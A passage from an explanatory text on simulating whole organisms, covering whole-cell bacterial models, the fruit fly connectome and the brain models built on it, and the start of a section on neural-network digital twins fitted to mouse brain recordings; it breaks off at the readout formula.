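A bacterium has no brain, but it is a complete organism that feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides. A few species do all this with about 500 genes, which makes them a much smaller starting point for simulating a whole organism than the roundworm, the usual first target for emulating an animal. Dividing in about the right time also gives a simulated bacterium an obvious task, which Markram's block of cortex lacked.

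A whole-cell model is a simulation that represents every known gene and main process of one living cell. Most genes are instructions for making a protein. A protein machine called RNA polymerase copies the gene into messenger RNA, and larger machines called ribosomes read it and assemble the protein. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up the chemical reactions that turn food into building materials and energy. The cell carries much of that energy in a small molecule called ATP, which many of its processes use up.

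### Twenty-eight models in one

*A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues, 2012) described the first whole-cell model. The team chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite of the human urinary and genital tract, because it has only 525 genes. On SimTK, where the team shares its code, its stated goal is to model "the entire life cycle" of a living organism.

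The team collected information from more than 900 papers, books and databases and sorted the genes into 28 processes, such as metabolism, copying DNA, making proteins and dividing. They wrote a sub-model for each process, choosing mathematics to suit what biologists knew about it.

The modelers simulated metabolism with flux-balance analysis, which is useful when people know which reactions a cell can perform but not how fast each enzyme works. The method assumes that the cell uses up each intermediate chemical as fast as it makes it. Many combinations of reaction rates satisfy this, and the program typically picks the one that allows the most growth.

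The program treats the breakdown of RNA, by contrast, as a matter of chance. If half the messenger RNA in a cell breaks down every two minutes, each molecule has a chance of about ln 2 / 120, or 0.6%, of breaking down in any given second. In a cell with 200 such molecules, the program would destroy about one a second, chosen at random.

The sub-models exchange information through 16 shared variables, which include the number of each kind of molecule, the state of the chromosome and the cell's mass and shape. If S stands for all of these together, the program updates it once per simulated second:

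S(t + 1) = S(t) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₈

Each Δ is the change that one sub-model calculates from the current state. Before the sub-models run, the program divides up the molecules that several of them need, so that no two use the same molecule. For example, if the cell has 1,000 molecules of ATP and two sub-models need 900 and 300, the program might give them 750 and 250. It then runs all 28 sub-models, adds up the changes and starts on the next second. This only works if the processes being modelled have little effect on each other within a second, which Karr and colleagues assume.

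The loop ends when the cell has divided or the simulation reaches its time limit. This bacterium takes nine or ten hours to divide, so a complete life cycle needs more than 30,000 rounds.

### What the first model got right and wrong

The simulated cells doubled at about the right rate and had roughly the right chemical composition, but the team had used measurements of both to build the model. The independent tests were looser. For example, Karr and colleagues compared the predicted concentrations of small molecules with measurements from *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a much larger and better-studied bacterium. The predictions were within a factor of ten for every molecule in one dataset and for 70% of those in another.

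The length of the whole life cycle varied by only 9% between simulated cells, although the time they took to start copying their DNA varied by 64% and the copying itself by 38%. Cells that started late had longer to stockpile the building blocks of DNA, so they copied it faster and caught up. Nobody had programmed a mechanism to keep the cycle regular. The regularity came from connecting the sub-model for metabolism to the one for copying DNA, and effects like this are the main argument for simulating the whole cell instead of one process at a time.

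The team also deleted each gene in turn and checked whether the simulated cell could still grow and divide. This is a perturbation test, like removing the relay neuron from the three-neuron animal. The simulation's predictions about which genes are essential agreed with earlier experiments 79% of the time. Most genes in such a small genome are essential. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, a review of bacterial models, puts the number at 382 of 525. The simulation therefore did only slightly better than calling every gene essential, which would be right about 73% of the time.

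Building and testing the model helped find errors in the data it used. While assembling the data, Karr and colleagues found that the published measurement of DNA per cell was less than a third of what the chromosome must weigh, so at least one accepted number had to be wrong. The laboratory later compared simulated growth rates with those of 86 real strains that each lacked one non-essential gene. If a cell loses one of two enzymes that supply the same material and then grows more slowly than the model predicts, the remaining enzyme is probably slower than the modellers assumed. The laboratory used such mismatches to infer new values for several enzymes, and direct measurements supported them.

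### The larger bacterium

Markus Covert's laboratory at Stanford, which had built the first model, published a model of *E. coli* in 2020 with over 19,000 parameters. It is a whole-cell model in the sense that it covers the cell's main processes, but it includes only 1,214 of the bacterium's roughly 4,600 genes, about a quarter. Biologists don't know clearly what 38% of the genes do, and the model includes about two fifths of those with a known function.

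The *E. coli* model has better data, however. *Multi-scale models of whole cells*, a review of the field, reports that all the model's parameters came from measurements, compared with fewer than 30% for the *M. genitalium* model. Karr and colleagues describe more than 1,900 of the *M. genitalium* parameters as "experimentally observed". The two accounts probably differ because many of those observations came from other species.

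The laboratory used the model largely to check whether decades of published measurements were consistent with each other, and often they were not. With the reported numbers and speeds of ribosomes and RNA polymerases, the simulated cell could not grow as fast as real *E. coli*. The model also predicted that individual cells would sometimes spend part of their lives without any copies of a protein thought to be essential, and would survive.

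In 2023, researchers combined many copies of the model into simulated colonies (*Whole-cell modeling of E. coli colonies enables quantification of single-cell heterogeneity*). They added sub-models for the effects of two antibiotics, ampicillin and tetracycline, and used the colonies to study how responses to a drug vary among genetically identical cells.

### A cell made to be simple

Other researchers instead looked for a simpler cell. The J. Craig Venter Institute in California had built a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, by synthesising the genome of a goat parasite with as many genes as possible removed. With the remaining 493 genes, it can grow and divide in about 100 minutes. It is a sphere less than half a micrometre across.

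Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, modelled Syn3A with a rate for each reaction, so they did not have to assume that it grows as fast as it can. They calculated metabolism with ordinary differential equations, which treat the amount of each chemical as changing smoothly. For genes and messenger RNA, which are present in very small numbers, they simulated each reaction as happening at a random time.

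The team ran two versions of the simulation. The first treats the cell as a well-stirred liquid and follows it through a full cycle. The second gives every large molecule a position, and molecules have to drift into each other before they can react. This version was so slow that the team simulated only the first 20 minutes of eight cells. The 503 ribosomes started where an electron microscope had shown them in a real cell. Software generated a path for the chromosome between them and placed most of the roughly 77,000 proteins at random. Random placement matters far less here than random wiring does in a brain, because molecules in such a tiny cell soon mix anyway.

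In the well-stirred version, some cells failed although no one had programmed them to. Syn3A uses one molecule of a chemical called PEP to import each molecule of glucose, and it makes PEP by breaking glucose down. It also uses PEP to make ATP. A cell that uses too much PEP to make ATP can't import the glucose it needs to make more PEP. Of 207 simulated cells, 33 ran out of PEP and stopped breaking down sugar. Thornburg and colleagues reported results for the other 174.

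Those 33 might correspond to real cells that starve, or one of the rates might be slightly wrong. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025) point to a more general problem in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*. Almost every cell model sets limits the cell must stay within to survive, but modellers have no systematic way of choosing them. Without one, "the simulated cell survived" can mean different things in different models.

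### A full life cycle in three dimensions

In March 2026 the same group at the University of Illinois (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues) published *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. The paper describes a simulation of the whole cell cycle in three dimensions of space and one of time. In the model, the cell adds fats and proteins to its membrane, swells, copies its chromosome, moves the two copies apart and divides.

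To do this, the team had to combine several kinds of simulation. One treats the chromosome as a long chain that moves under random jostling, another tracks proteins and RNA on a grid with 10-nanometre spacing, and a third calculates the metabolism. The simulations exchange results throughout the run, so a shortage of DNA building blocks, for example, slows the copying of the chromosome.

Moving the chromosome took so much computing that the team gave it its own graphics processor (GPU), according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The extra detail is expensive even for the simplest known cell:

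| Model | Life simulated | Computing time | Compared with the real cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M. genitalium*, 2012 | One cycle, 9 to 10 hours | 10 to 24 hours | Equally fast to about 2.5 times slower |
| Syn3A with positions, 2022 | 20 minutes | 8 to 10 hours on a GPU | 24 to 30 times slower |
| Syn3A with positions, 2026 | One cycle, 105 minutes | 4 to 6 days on two GPUs | 55 to 82 times slower |

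(The range in the first row comes from two sources. The review of bacterial models gives ten hours for one division, and *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge*, about a contest to recover the model's parameters, gives about a day on one processor core.)

ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that the team simulated 50 cells, using about 15,000 GPU-hours. The average length of the simulated cell cycle was within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced the measured ratio of the amount of DNA where copying starts to the amount where it ends, a measure of how far copying has progressed in a population of cells.

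The agreement is impressive, but part of it was built in. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, new experiments on DNA replication and cell division both guided and validated the simulations, and the team refined the model by testing it repeatedly against experiments. Imaging data also constrained how the membrane grew, according to the published abstract. A cycle of the right length is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the team had fixed the model before measuring the cell, as Markram's team did with calcium.

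The model also has known gaps. It doesn't let several ribosomes read the same messenger RNA at once, as they often do in real cells, so it makes too little of some large proteins. No one knows exactly how Syn3A separates the two copies of its chromosome, either. The simulation includes proteins that loop the DNA and others that untangle it, but according to ScienceBlog it also needs an artificial force to push the copies apart. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (2026) confirms that researchers are still working out how much each natural mechanism contributes.

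Even this model doesn't follow individual atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a finer model of Syn3A, which another group assembled from small clusters of atoms. It contains 7,193 proteins and has half the diameter of a typical cell, so about an eighth of the volume. It shows how the molecules might fit together at one moment, and is far from simulating a life cycle.

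### Borrowed rates and unknown genes

Most of the reaction rates in the 2022 model came from related organisms, because nobody had measured them in Syn3A. The team took them from databases and older papers, and filled in some missing or doubtful values by comparison with three other bacteria. They also lacked absolute concentrations for Syn3A's small molecules, so they scaled the starting values mainly from *E. coli*. The data on the cell's shape, ribosomes and protein counts came from Syn3A itself. Because the protein counts also determined how often each gene is read in the model, realistic protein levels are not independent evidence of its accuracy.

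The tests also relied on data from other species. In the model, each messenger RNA's lifetime depended on its length and how soon it drifted into the machinery that breaks it down, and was not set in advance. The average lifetime was reasonably close to a measured value of two minutes, but that value came from a 1969 measurement in a different mycoplasma.

Borrowed rates are educated guesses, but for some genes modellers don't even know which reaction to add. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (2019) listed 91 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions, and Thornburg and colleagues gave 87 in 2022, or about a fifth. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) identified 30 such genes that the cell can't live without.

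The 2022 model includes several metabolic reactions that the cell seems to need but no known gene accounts for. The team assumed that each reaction is carried out by one of the cell's uncharacterised proteins.

*Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, a 2023 review, reports that researchers have since assigned functions to all 452 genes by comparing sequences, predicted protein structures and other data. These assignments should help modellers, but they are predictions until someone tests them in the laboratory. Modellers also can't tell from a label such as "probable transporter" what the protein transports or how fast.

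The 2022 model simulates the transcription of all 493 genes and the production of all 452 proteins, but a protein without a known function has no reaction to carry out. Deleting its gene should therefore make almost no difference to the simulated cell, or perhaps help it slightly by saving energy. The real cell, however, dies if the deleted gene is one of the 30 essential genes whose function is unknown.

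### Virtual cells trained on data

Since about 2024, many researchers have used "virtual cell" in a different sense, to mean a neural network trained on measurements from millions of cells. Charlotte Bunne and colleagues set out the idea in *How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of these models use counts of messenger RNA in single cells, usually human ones. One of the best known, scGPT, was trained on data from about 33 million human cells. A typical task is to predict how RNA levels will change if researchers switch a gene on or off or add a drug.

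A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, far beyond what a Syn3A-style model can handle at present, so it makes sense to try training neural networks to predict directly how cells respond to genetic changes. It is hard to know whether such a network has learned much about cells. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested this in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), using data from an experiment that had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs. They trained the networks on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other half.

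The competing method predicted the effect of altering two genes by adding their single effects. If raising the activity of gene A increases a certain RNA by 2 units and raising that of gene B lowers it by 1, the method predicts an increase of 1 when both are raised. It can't predict any interaction between the genes, yet it had a smaller error than every network tested. In a second test, on genes that were not altered in the training data, no network consistently did better than predicting the average response every time.

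Newer models may be better. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported in 2025 that its State model outperformed simple baselines after training on data from more than 100 million treated cells. But State mainly predicts how one type of cell will respond to a treatment already tested on other types. This is useful, but it is different from predicting the effect of a treatment that hasn't been tested on any cells.

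Trained virtual cells would still be functional models even with a perfect score, because the network's internal numbers don't represent ribosomes, enzymes or a chromosome. The usual way of counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so most of the training data consists of snapshots rather than records of one cell growing and dividing. A trained virtual cell differs from a whole-cell model in roughly the same way that a network fitted to the worm's recorded activity differs from a model built from the worm's wiring.

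### Has anyone emulated an organism?

The 2026 model of the Syn3A cell is the strongest candidate so far for a simulation of a whole organism. It covers a complete life cycle and matches several measurements reasonably closely, but only for a very simple cell in favorable laboratory conditions.

An emulation would also have to reproduce the cell's internal causes. For Syn3A, the number and position of each kind of molecule would have to change by the same rules as in the real cell. The model does not meet this condition, because it applies an artificial force to the chromosomes and gives some essential proteins no function. It is therefore too early to say that a living organism has been emulated, even at this level.

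The obvious test is to delete genes again. Researchers would remove each of the 493 genes from the 2026 model in turn and predict which cells die and how fast the others grow, keeping the rest of the model unchanged throughout. Experiments have already shown which of Syn3A's genes are essential, so much of the data needed to check the predictions exists. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports a simpler version of this test, for metabolism alone, in which the predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with experiments, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

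The full test would be possible but would take a lot of computing time. At 300 GPU-hours per cell, one run for each gene would take about 150,000 GPU-hours, ten times what the team used for its 50 cells. In practice it would take more, because a cell that loses a gene still has the proteins it made beforehand and may run short only after several divisions, so the runs would have to be longer. Modellers would also need to try other foods and temperatures, where rates taken from another species are more likely to be wrong.

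## The fruit fly's wiring diagram and the first models that ran on it, 2018–2024

People who study the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* now have a complete map of the brain they want to model, which Markram's team did not. They also have strains of fly in which they can switch a single type of neuron on or off with light. If a model predicts that a certain neuron makes the fly stick out its mouthparts, they can switch on that neuron in real flies and see whether it does.

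Two models published in *Nature* in 2024 tested how well the fly's wiring explains what its neurons do. One covers nearly the whole brain and treats all neurons as identical. The other covers part of the visual system and fills in the unknown values by training. Earlier modellers had to guess the wiring. For example, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) describes a network of 20,089 neurons whose connections came from software that predicted them from images of neurons.

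### How FlyWire mapped a brain

In 2013 Davi Bock, then at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and his colleagues hardened the brain of an adult female fruit fly in a chemical bath. They cut the brain, which was smaller than a poppy seed, into 7,050 sections and took about 21 million pictures, according to The New York Times (2024). They made the images public in 2018.

Mala Murthy and Sebastian Seung, the critic of Blue Brain, then led an effort at Princeton, named FlyWire, to trace the neurons in these images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes how people used a shared online system to correct the tracing software's mistakes, such as two neurons that passed straight through each other. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge later did most of the rest, with help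 from volunteers.

The corrections took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a little under half an hour per neuron.

The finished map has 139,255 neurons, which biologists have sorted into more than 8,400 types, and 54.5 million synapses between them. Software found about 130 million synapses in the whole brain, so more than half are missing from the wiring diagram. Presumably most of these have one side on a small fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. If every connection has lost roughly the same share of its synapses, a modeller may be able to compensate by multiplying all the counts by the same number.

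The map also includes a prediction of each neuron's transmitter, made by a program that Nils Eckstein and his colleagues trained to identify transmitters from the appearance of synapses. The program labels about 55% of the neurons as releasing acetylcholine, which usually excites other neurons in the fly, 24% as releasing glutamate, and 14% as releasing GABA, which inhibits them. It labels the other 7% as releasing dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which act largely as neuromodulators.

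The FlyWire map comes from one fly, but fly brains are very alike. Its strong connections and the number of cells of each type largely match those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need to learn and remember smells. Its principal neurons vary a lot between flies, and some of their connections look nearly random. The FlyWire map stops at the neck, though a 2026 map of a male fly continues into the nerve cord.

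### A brain of identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of the FlyWire map into a running model of 127,400 neurons. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with exactly the same properties as all the others. The only differences between them are in their connections, and the strength of a connection is simply:

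w = number of synapses × sign × 0.275 millivolts

The sign is −1 if Eckstein's program assigned GABA or glutamate to more than half of the sending neuron's synapses, and +1 otherwise. Neurons that release dopamine or serotonin therefore count as excitatory.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Resting voltage, and voltage after a spike | −52 millivolts |
| Threshold | −45 millivolts |
| Time constant of the membrane (T) | 20 milliseconds |
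| Time constant of synaptic input (τ) | 5 milliseconds |
| Delay between a spike and its effect | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Pause after each spike | 2.2 milliseconds |
| Weight of one synapse | 0.275 millivolts |

The team adjusted only the last of these numbers, 0.275, and took the others from earlier models and experiments on flies. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the motor neuron MN9 reaches about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthparts. By contrast, the Hiroshima team had to search for the strengths of all their worm's connections at once.

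The model has no background activity, so its neurons are silent until the experimenter makes some of them fire. It also does not learn, because its connections do not change with use. Shiu and colleagues usually ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time, with the chosen neurons firing at random moments around a set average rate. Each simulated second took about five minutes on a single processor thread, about 300 times longer than in the fly.

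### How many synapses it takes to fire a neuron

The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest. Shiu and colleagues describe 0.275 millivolts as the change in voltage that one synapse causes, which suggests that 26 synapses acting together would be enough. Their equations give a much higher number, because an incoming spike doesn't change the voltage directly. It adds w to a separate input, g, which pushes the voltage up while it fades:

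T · dV/dt = g − (V − V_rest)

τ · dg/dt = −g

The input fades four times as fast as the membrane responds, so most of it is gone before the voltage rises very far. Solving the two equations for a single burst of input gives a peak voltage of (τ/T)^(T/(T−τ)) times the original g, reached after about 9 milliseconds. With τ = 5 and T = 20, this factor is 0.157. Each synapse therefore raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, and about 162 excitatory synapses must act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

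A neuron needs fewer synapses to reach threshold when spikes arrive repeatedly, because their effects overlap. A synapse that receives 100 spikes a second adds an average of 0.275 × 100 × 0.005, or about 0.14 millivolts, to g. Fifty-one such synapses hold g at about 7 millivolts, just enough to bring the neuron to threshold. A neuron in this model therefore responds mostly to strong, sustained input, and a weak connection makes little difference unless many others are active too.

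### Sugar and bitter

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis to eat. The circuit behind this response was a good one to model first because biologists had already identified the taste neurons at one end and the motor neurons at the other, and both are inside the mapped brain.

Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar neurons on one side of the model, which made MN9 and other motor neurons used for feeding fire. The MN9 on the opposite side fired more strongly, consistent with the way real flies bend the proboscis towards the food. To check that the response depended on the fly's actual wiring, the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths and ran the model again. MN9 fired in only one of 100 shuffled brains, but in every run with the real wiring.

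Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded.

An earlier study had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis when switched on. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond and that eight of them activate MN9. It was less accurate in predicting which types the fly needs to extend its proboscis. The earlier study had found five, and in the model, silencing three of the five reduced the firing of MN9 by more than 20%.

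The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The team activated each type in the model and then, using light, in ten real flies, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model predicted movement for 11 types, and ten of those did cause it. It predicted none for the other 95, but four of them also caused it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, compared with 92 for a rule that always predicted no movement. That rule would score so high because most of these neurons don't move the proboscis, so a better measure of the model is that it found ten of the 14 types that do, with only one false positive.

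The model also predicted, more surprisingly, that taste neurons carrying the receptor Ir94e inhibit MN9. These neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and biologists had suggested that they attract flies to it. When the team activated them in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water. The model was also roughly right about the strength of the effect. It predicted that bitter-sensing neurons could block the response to strong sugar but the Ir94e neurons could not, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

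This success depends on the assumption that glutamate inhibits. In flies it can excite or inhibit, and nobody can yet predict which it does at each connection in the brain. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory in the model, the predicted inhibition by bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared, and the share of false alarms in the large test rose from 1% to 16%. As with the three-neuron animal, the exact strength of connections mattered less than whether they excited or inhibited. Changing the weight of a synapse by 30% in either direction still left accuracy across all their tests at 85% or above.

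### Water and grooming

The same model predicted that sugar and water share much of their circuit. At input levels that made MN9 fire 40 times a second, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. The two tastes also reinforced each other. This suggested that the sugar-sensing neurons might help a fly respond to plain water, which nobody had shown. When the team silenced them, fewer thirsty flies extended the proboscis to water.

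They then silenced individual types of neuron in thirsty flies. The model had predicted that six of these types were necessary for the response to water, and five were. It had predicted that another five were unnecessary, and all but one, a type called Usnea, were.

Grooming was a more independent test of the model, because the team had used the sugar circuit to set the weight of a synapse. When dust or touch disturbs a fly's antennae, sensory neurons at the base of the antennae make the fly clean them with its front legs. Earlier experiments had traced the signal through two types of neuron in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2, to two other types that carry commands towards the legs. Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the sensory neurons in the model and searched for neurons that could activate these command neurons or were necessary for activating them. Almost all the neurons they found belonged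 to the known circuit.

Two groups of these sensory neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses. The full model predicted that only JO-CE would activate aBN1 strongly, and the team found the same when they imaged aBN1 in real flies. Someone looking only at the direct connections would have expected both groups to make it fire. Neither has the 162 synapses needed to do so with one simultaneous spike, but at 100 spikes a second they would push aBN1 towards voltages about 14 and 11 millivolts above rest, which is enough. In the model, JO-F has a weaker effect because it also activates three inhibitory neurons that suppress aBN1, and removing them lets aBN1 fire. Nobody had tested this explanation in a fly when the paper appeared.

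### Where 91% and 95% come from

Altogether, Shiu and colleagues compared 164 predictions with experiments, and 91% were right. Excluding the test of 106 types, in which the answer was usually "no", 84% were right.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company Shiu had joined, connected the model to a simulated body. The company claimed that the 2024 model had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, in an announcement quoted in Human Progress' *the first multi behavior brain upload*, and Futurism repeated the number. In another announcement, Eon Systems (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the "uploaded fly".

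The 95% most likely comes from the large test alone, since 101 out of 106 is 95%. The numbers are consistent with this. The other 58 predictions were 84% accurate, which means about 49 were right, and 150 out of 164 is 91%. (The paper also contains a few other figures of about 95%, but they measure how often a model with altered settings agreed with the original model, not with a fly.)

Both numbers count answers to narrow questions, such as whether a given neuron responds to water or whether activating it lifts the proboscis. They don't measure the share of a fly's behaviour that the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues asked these questions about two circuits that biologists already understood fairly well, before the model had a body. They warn that even the firing rates it predicts are unlikely to be accurate, and recommend looking only at broad differences between conditions. The model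 also happens to contain 91% of the neurons in the finished FlyWire map, but that is a separate measurement.

### A visual system trained on film clips

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues trained a network with the fly's wiring to detect motion, as this part of the brain does. They kept the wiring fixed while the training program searched for values of the unmeasured properties.

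Their model covers 64 types of neuron behind the fly's right eye, where nearly the same circuit repeats in columns, one for each facet of the eye. The team assembled a standard column from partial maps made at Janelia, not from FlyWire, and repeated it 721 times. The result has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that this model is a template and does not describe the brain of any particular fly.

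Many neurons in this region don't spike, so the model uses smoothly varying voltages. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses times a sign times a scale factor, as in Shiu's model, but here each pair of connected neuron types has its own scale factor. Ten synapses from one type to another are always twice as strong as five, but ten between two other types may have a very different effect. Each type also has its own resting voltage and time constant. That leaves 734 unknown values, compared with more than a million if the team had to find every possible connection separately.

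They showed the network clips from an animated film and trained it to work out how each part of the picture was moving. A second, smaller network read the answer from the activity of the model neurons at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the fly network had to do that part. After each attempt, the program changed the 734 values slightly to reduce the error. The team repeated the training 50 times, never using recordings from a fly, and got 50 different sets of values.

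They then compared the models with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker, and experiments had established the preference of 32 of the modelled types. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the model that performed best on the motion task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5, the fly's best-known motion detectors, detect motion, and that T4 responds to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones. Some predictions were wrong. In one set of tests, for example, the response of a type called Tm4 to brief flashes went in the wrong direction in the best group of models.

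Models with the right wiring and signs but random values for the unknowns also predicted the brightness preferences accurately, so the perfect score is only weak evidence that the training worked. These models were poor at predicting which neurons detect motion and in which direction, so training was necessary for those predictions.

Even then, the wiring and the task together didn't always lead to the right answer. In the fly, one type of T4 neuron prefers upward motion. Some of the 50 models reproduced this, but in others the neuron preferred downward motion or had no preference. The group with the correct answer had the lowest average error on the motion task, but only slightly, at 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357 for the other two groups. The upward and downward models also differed in their predictions for two of the neurons that feed into T4. An experimenter who measured T4 could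 therefore rule out the wrong models and learn something about those two neurons as well.

This method is harder to apply elsewhere because modellers have to know what a circuit is for before they can train a model of it. Motion detection is one of the best-understood functions of the fly's brain. For most other regions, modellers would have to guess the task, and training a network on the wrong task could produce the wrong values.

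### Why the wiring predicts so much in a fly

The fly model did better than the far more detailed models of the worm, even though its neurons are identical and it has only one adjustable number. This is partly because its tests were easier. Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response across thousands of pairs of worm neurons, while Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about strong pathways. Nobody has yet made a comparison like Randi's for the whole fly brain.

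But the fly also has advantages. Mineault argues that brains vary little from one fly to another and that much of what their circuits do comes from the wiring, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning. For example, the fly's compass is a ring of neurons whose connections shift the active spot around the ring as the fly turns, so a person can understand much of what it does from the wiring diagram. If evolution has built a behaviour into the connections, synapse counts should contain much of the information a modeller needs.

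The circuits that Shiu and colleagues tested are also short. A touch signal from the antenna can reach a command neuron through a single intermediate neuron, and taste signals pass through only a few stages on the way to MN9. An error in the strength of one synapse has little chance to grow over so few steps. In a circuit where activity loops many times, small errors could add up until the model behaves completely differently from the fly.

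The rest of the brain may not interfere much either. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that short paths join almost any two neurons in the fly. But in a mathematical model of the brain's activity, small groups of neurons behave largely independently, so stimulating one group has little effect on the others. If this is also true of living flies, a model can reproduce feeding correctly even if it is wrong about most of the brain. This independence is still a prediction from the wiring, and according to the paper, testing it would require stimulating neurons across the fly's brain.

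Lappalainen and colleagues offer another explanation, that each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others. They tested this on artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they trained a copy on the same task, giving it the original's wiring but not its connection strengths. When the original had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of neurons in the copy correlated with the original at 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation was only 0.38. A sparse network has fewer ways of doing a task, so the copy is more likely to find the same one. When the copy also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the network was. Synapse counts provide such estimates for the fly, so this result is encouraging, although an artificial network has none of the fly's chemistry.

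### Where these models should fail

The clearest failures of Shiu's model have identifiable causes. Phantom, one of the ten sugar-related types, makes a real fly extend its proboscis but has no effect on MN9 in the model. Phantom seems to be inhibitory, and so does its main target, a neuron called Scapula, which connects to a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a real fly Scapula is always slightly active and inhibits that neuron, and that Phantom reduces this inhibition. In the model Scapula is already silent, so Phantom has no inhibition to reduce. Any circuit that works by removing inhibition will have the same problem unless something else in the simulation switches the inhibition on.

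The model's prediction for Usnea, the exception in the water test, probably failed because the model leaves out neuropeptides. It predicted that silencing Usnea would not affect the response to sugar, but flies need the neuron for that response. When the team blocked a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if the whole neuron had been silenced, so Usnea seems to act at least partly through peptides. The model includes the dopamine and serotonin neurons but probably simulates them incorrectly, because it treats them as ordinary excitatory cells that act within milliseconds.

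The model also responds to sugar in the same way whether the fly is starving or has just eaten. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. A modeller could imitate this by turning the input up or down, but would have to decide how hungry the fly is, because the simulation cannot become hungry. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) lists internal state, hormonal changes and learning among the features still largely missing.

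Learning is likely to be the hardest of these to add. When the FlyWire map came out, Seung told The New York Times that mind uploading, "for a fly, at least", was becoming mainstream science. The map records the connections of one particular fly, and those in the mushroom body may well reflect some of the smells she had learned. But Shiu and colleagues did not test their model for such memories, and nobody had trained the fly on a known smell before her brain went into the chemical bath. Even if she had been trained, they would have had to infer the memory from synapse counts, and a synapse can strengthen or weaken without changing the count.

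## Models fitted to recorded brain activity, 2023–2026

Researchers modelling the fly brain could start from a complete wiring diagram. No such diagram exists for the mouse, and according to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that correcting errors in the traced neurons alone would cost at least $7 billion. Recording a mouse's neurons is much cheaper, so many laboratories instead train artificial neural networks to reproduce the activity they record.

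Researchers often call a model fitted to recorded brain activity a digital twin. The best-known one predicts how neurons in part of a mouse's visual system respond to video, but it does not go on learning as a mouse would. Existing twins are far more limited than the digital twin of popular use, which IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes as a copy of one particular brain that can still learn, adapt and respond like the original.

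### How to train a digital twin

Wang, Fahey and colleagues built this twin from recordings of about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025). Each mouse watched videos with its head held still but could walk on a treadmill. A microscope imaged the calcium in thousands of its neurons six or seven times a second, and a camera tracked its eye.

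The network has four parts:

- The first uses the position of the eye to work out what image reaches the retina.
- The second turns the mouse's running speed and pupil size into a rough measure of how alert it is.
- The core, by far the largest part, combines the video and the alertness signal into 512 features at each place in the image. A feature might respond to an edge moving in a certain direction, for example, but the training decides what each one is.
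- The readout predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from the features at one place.

For a single neuron, the readout is a short formula:

r = exp(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + b)

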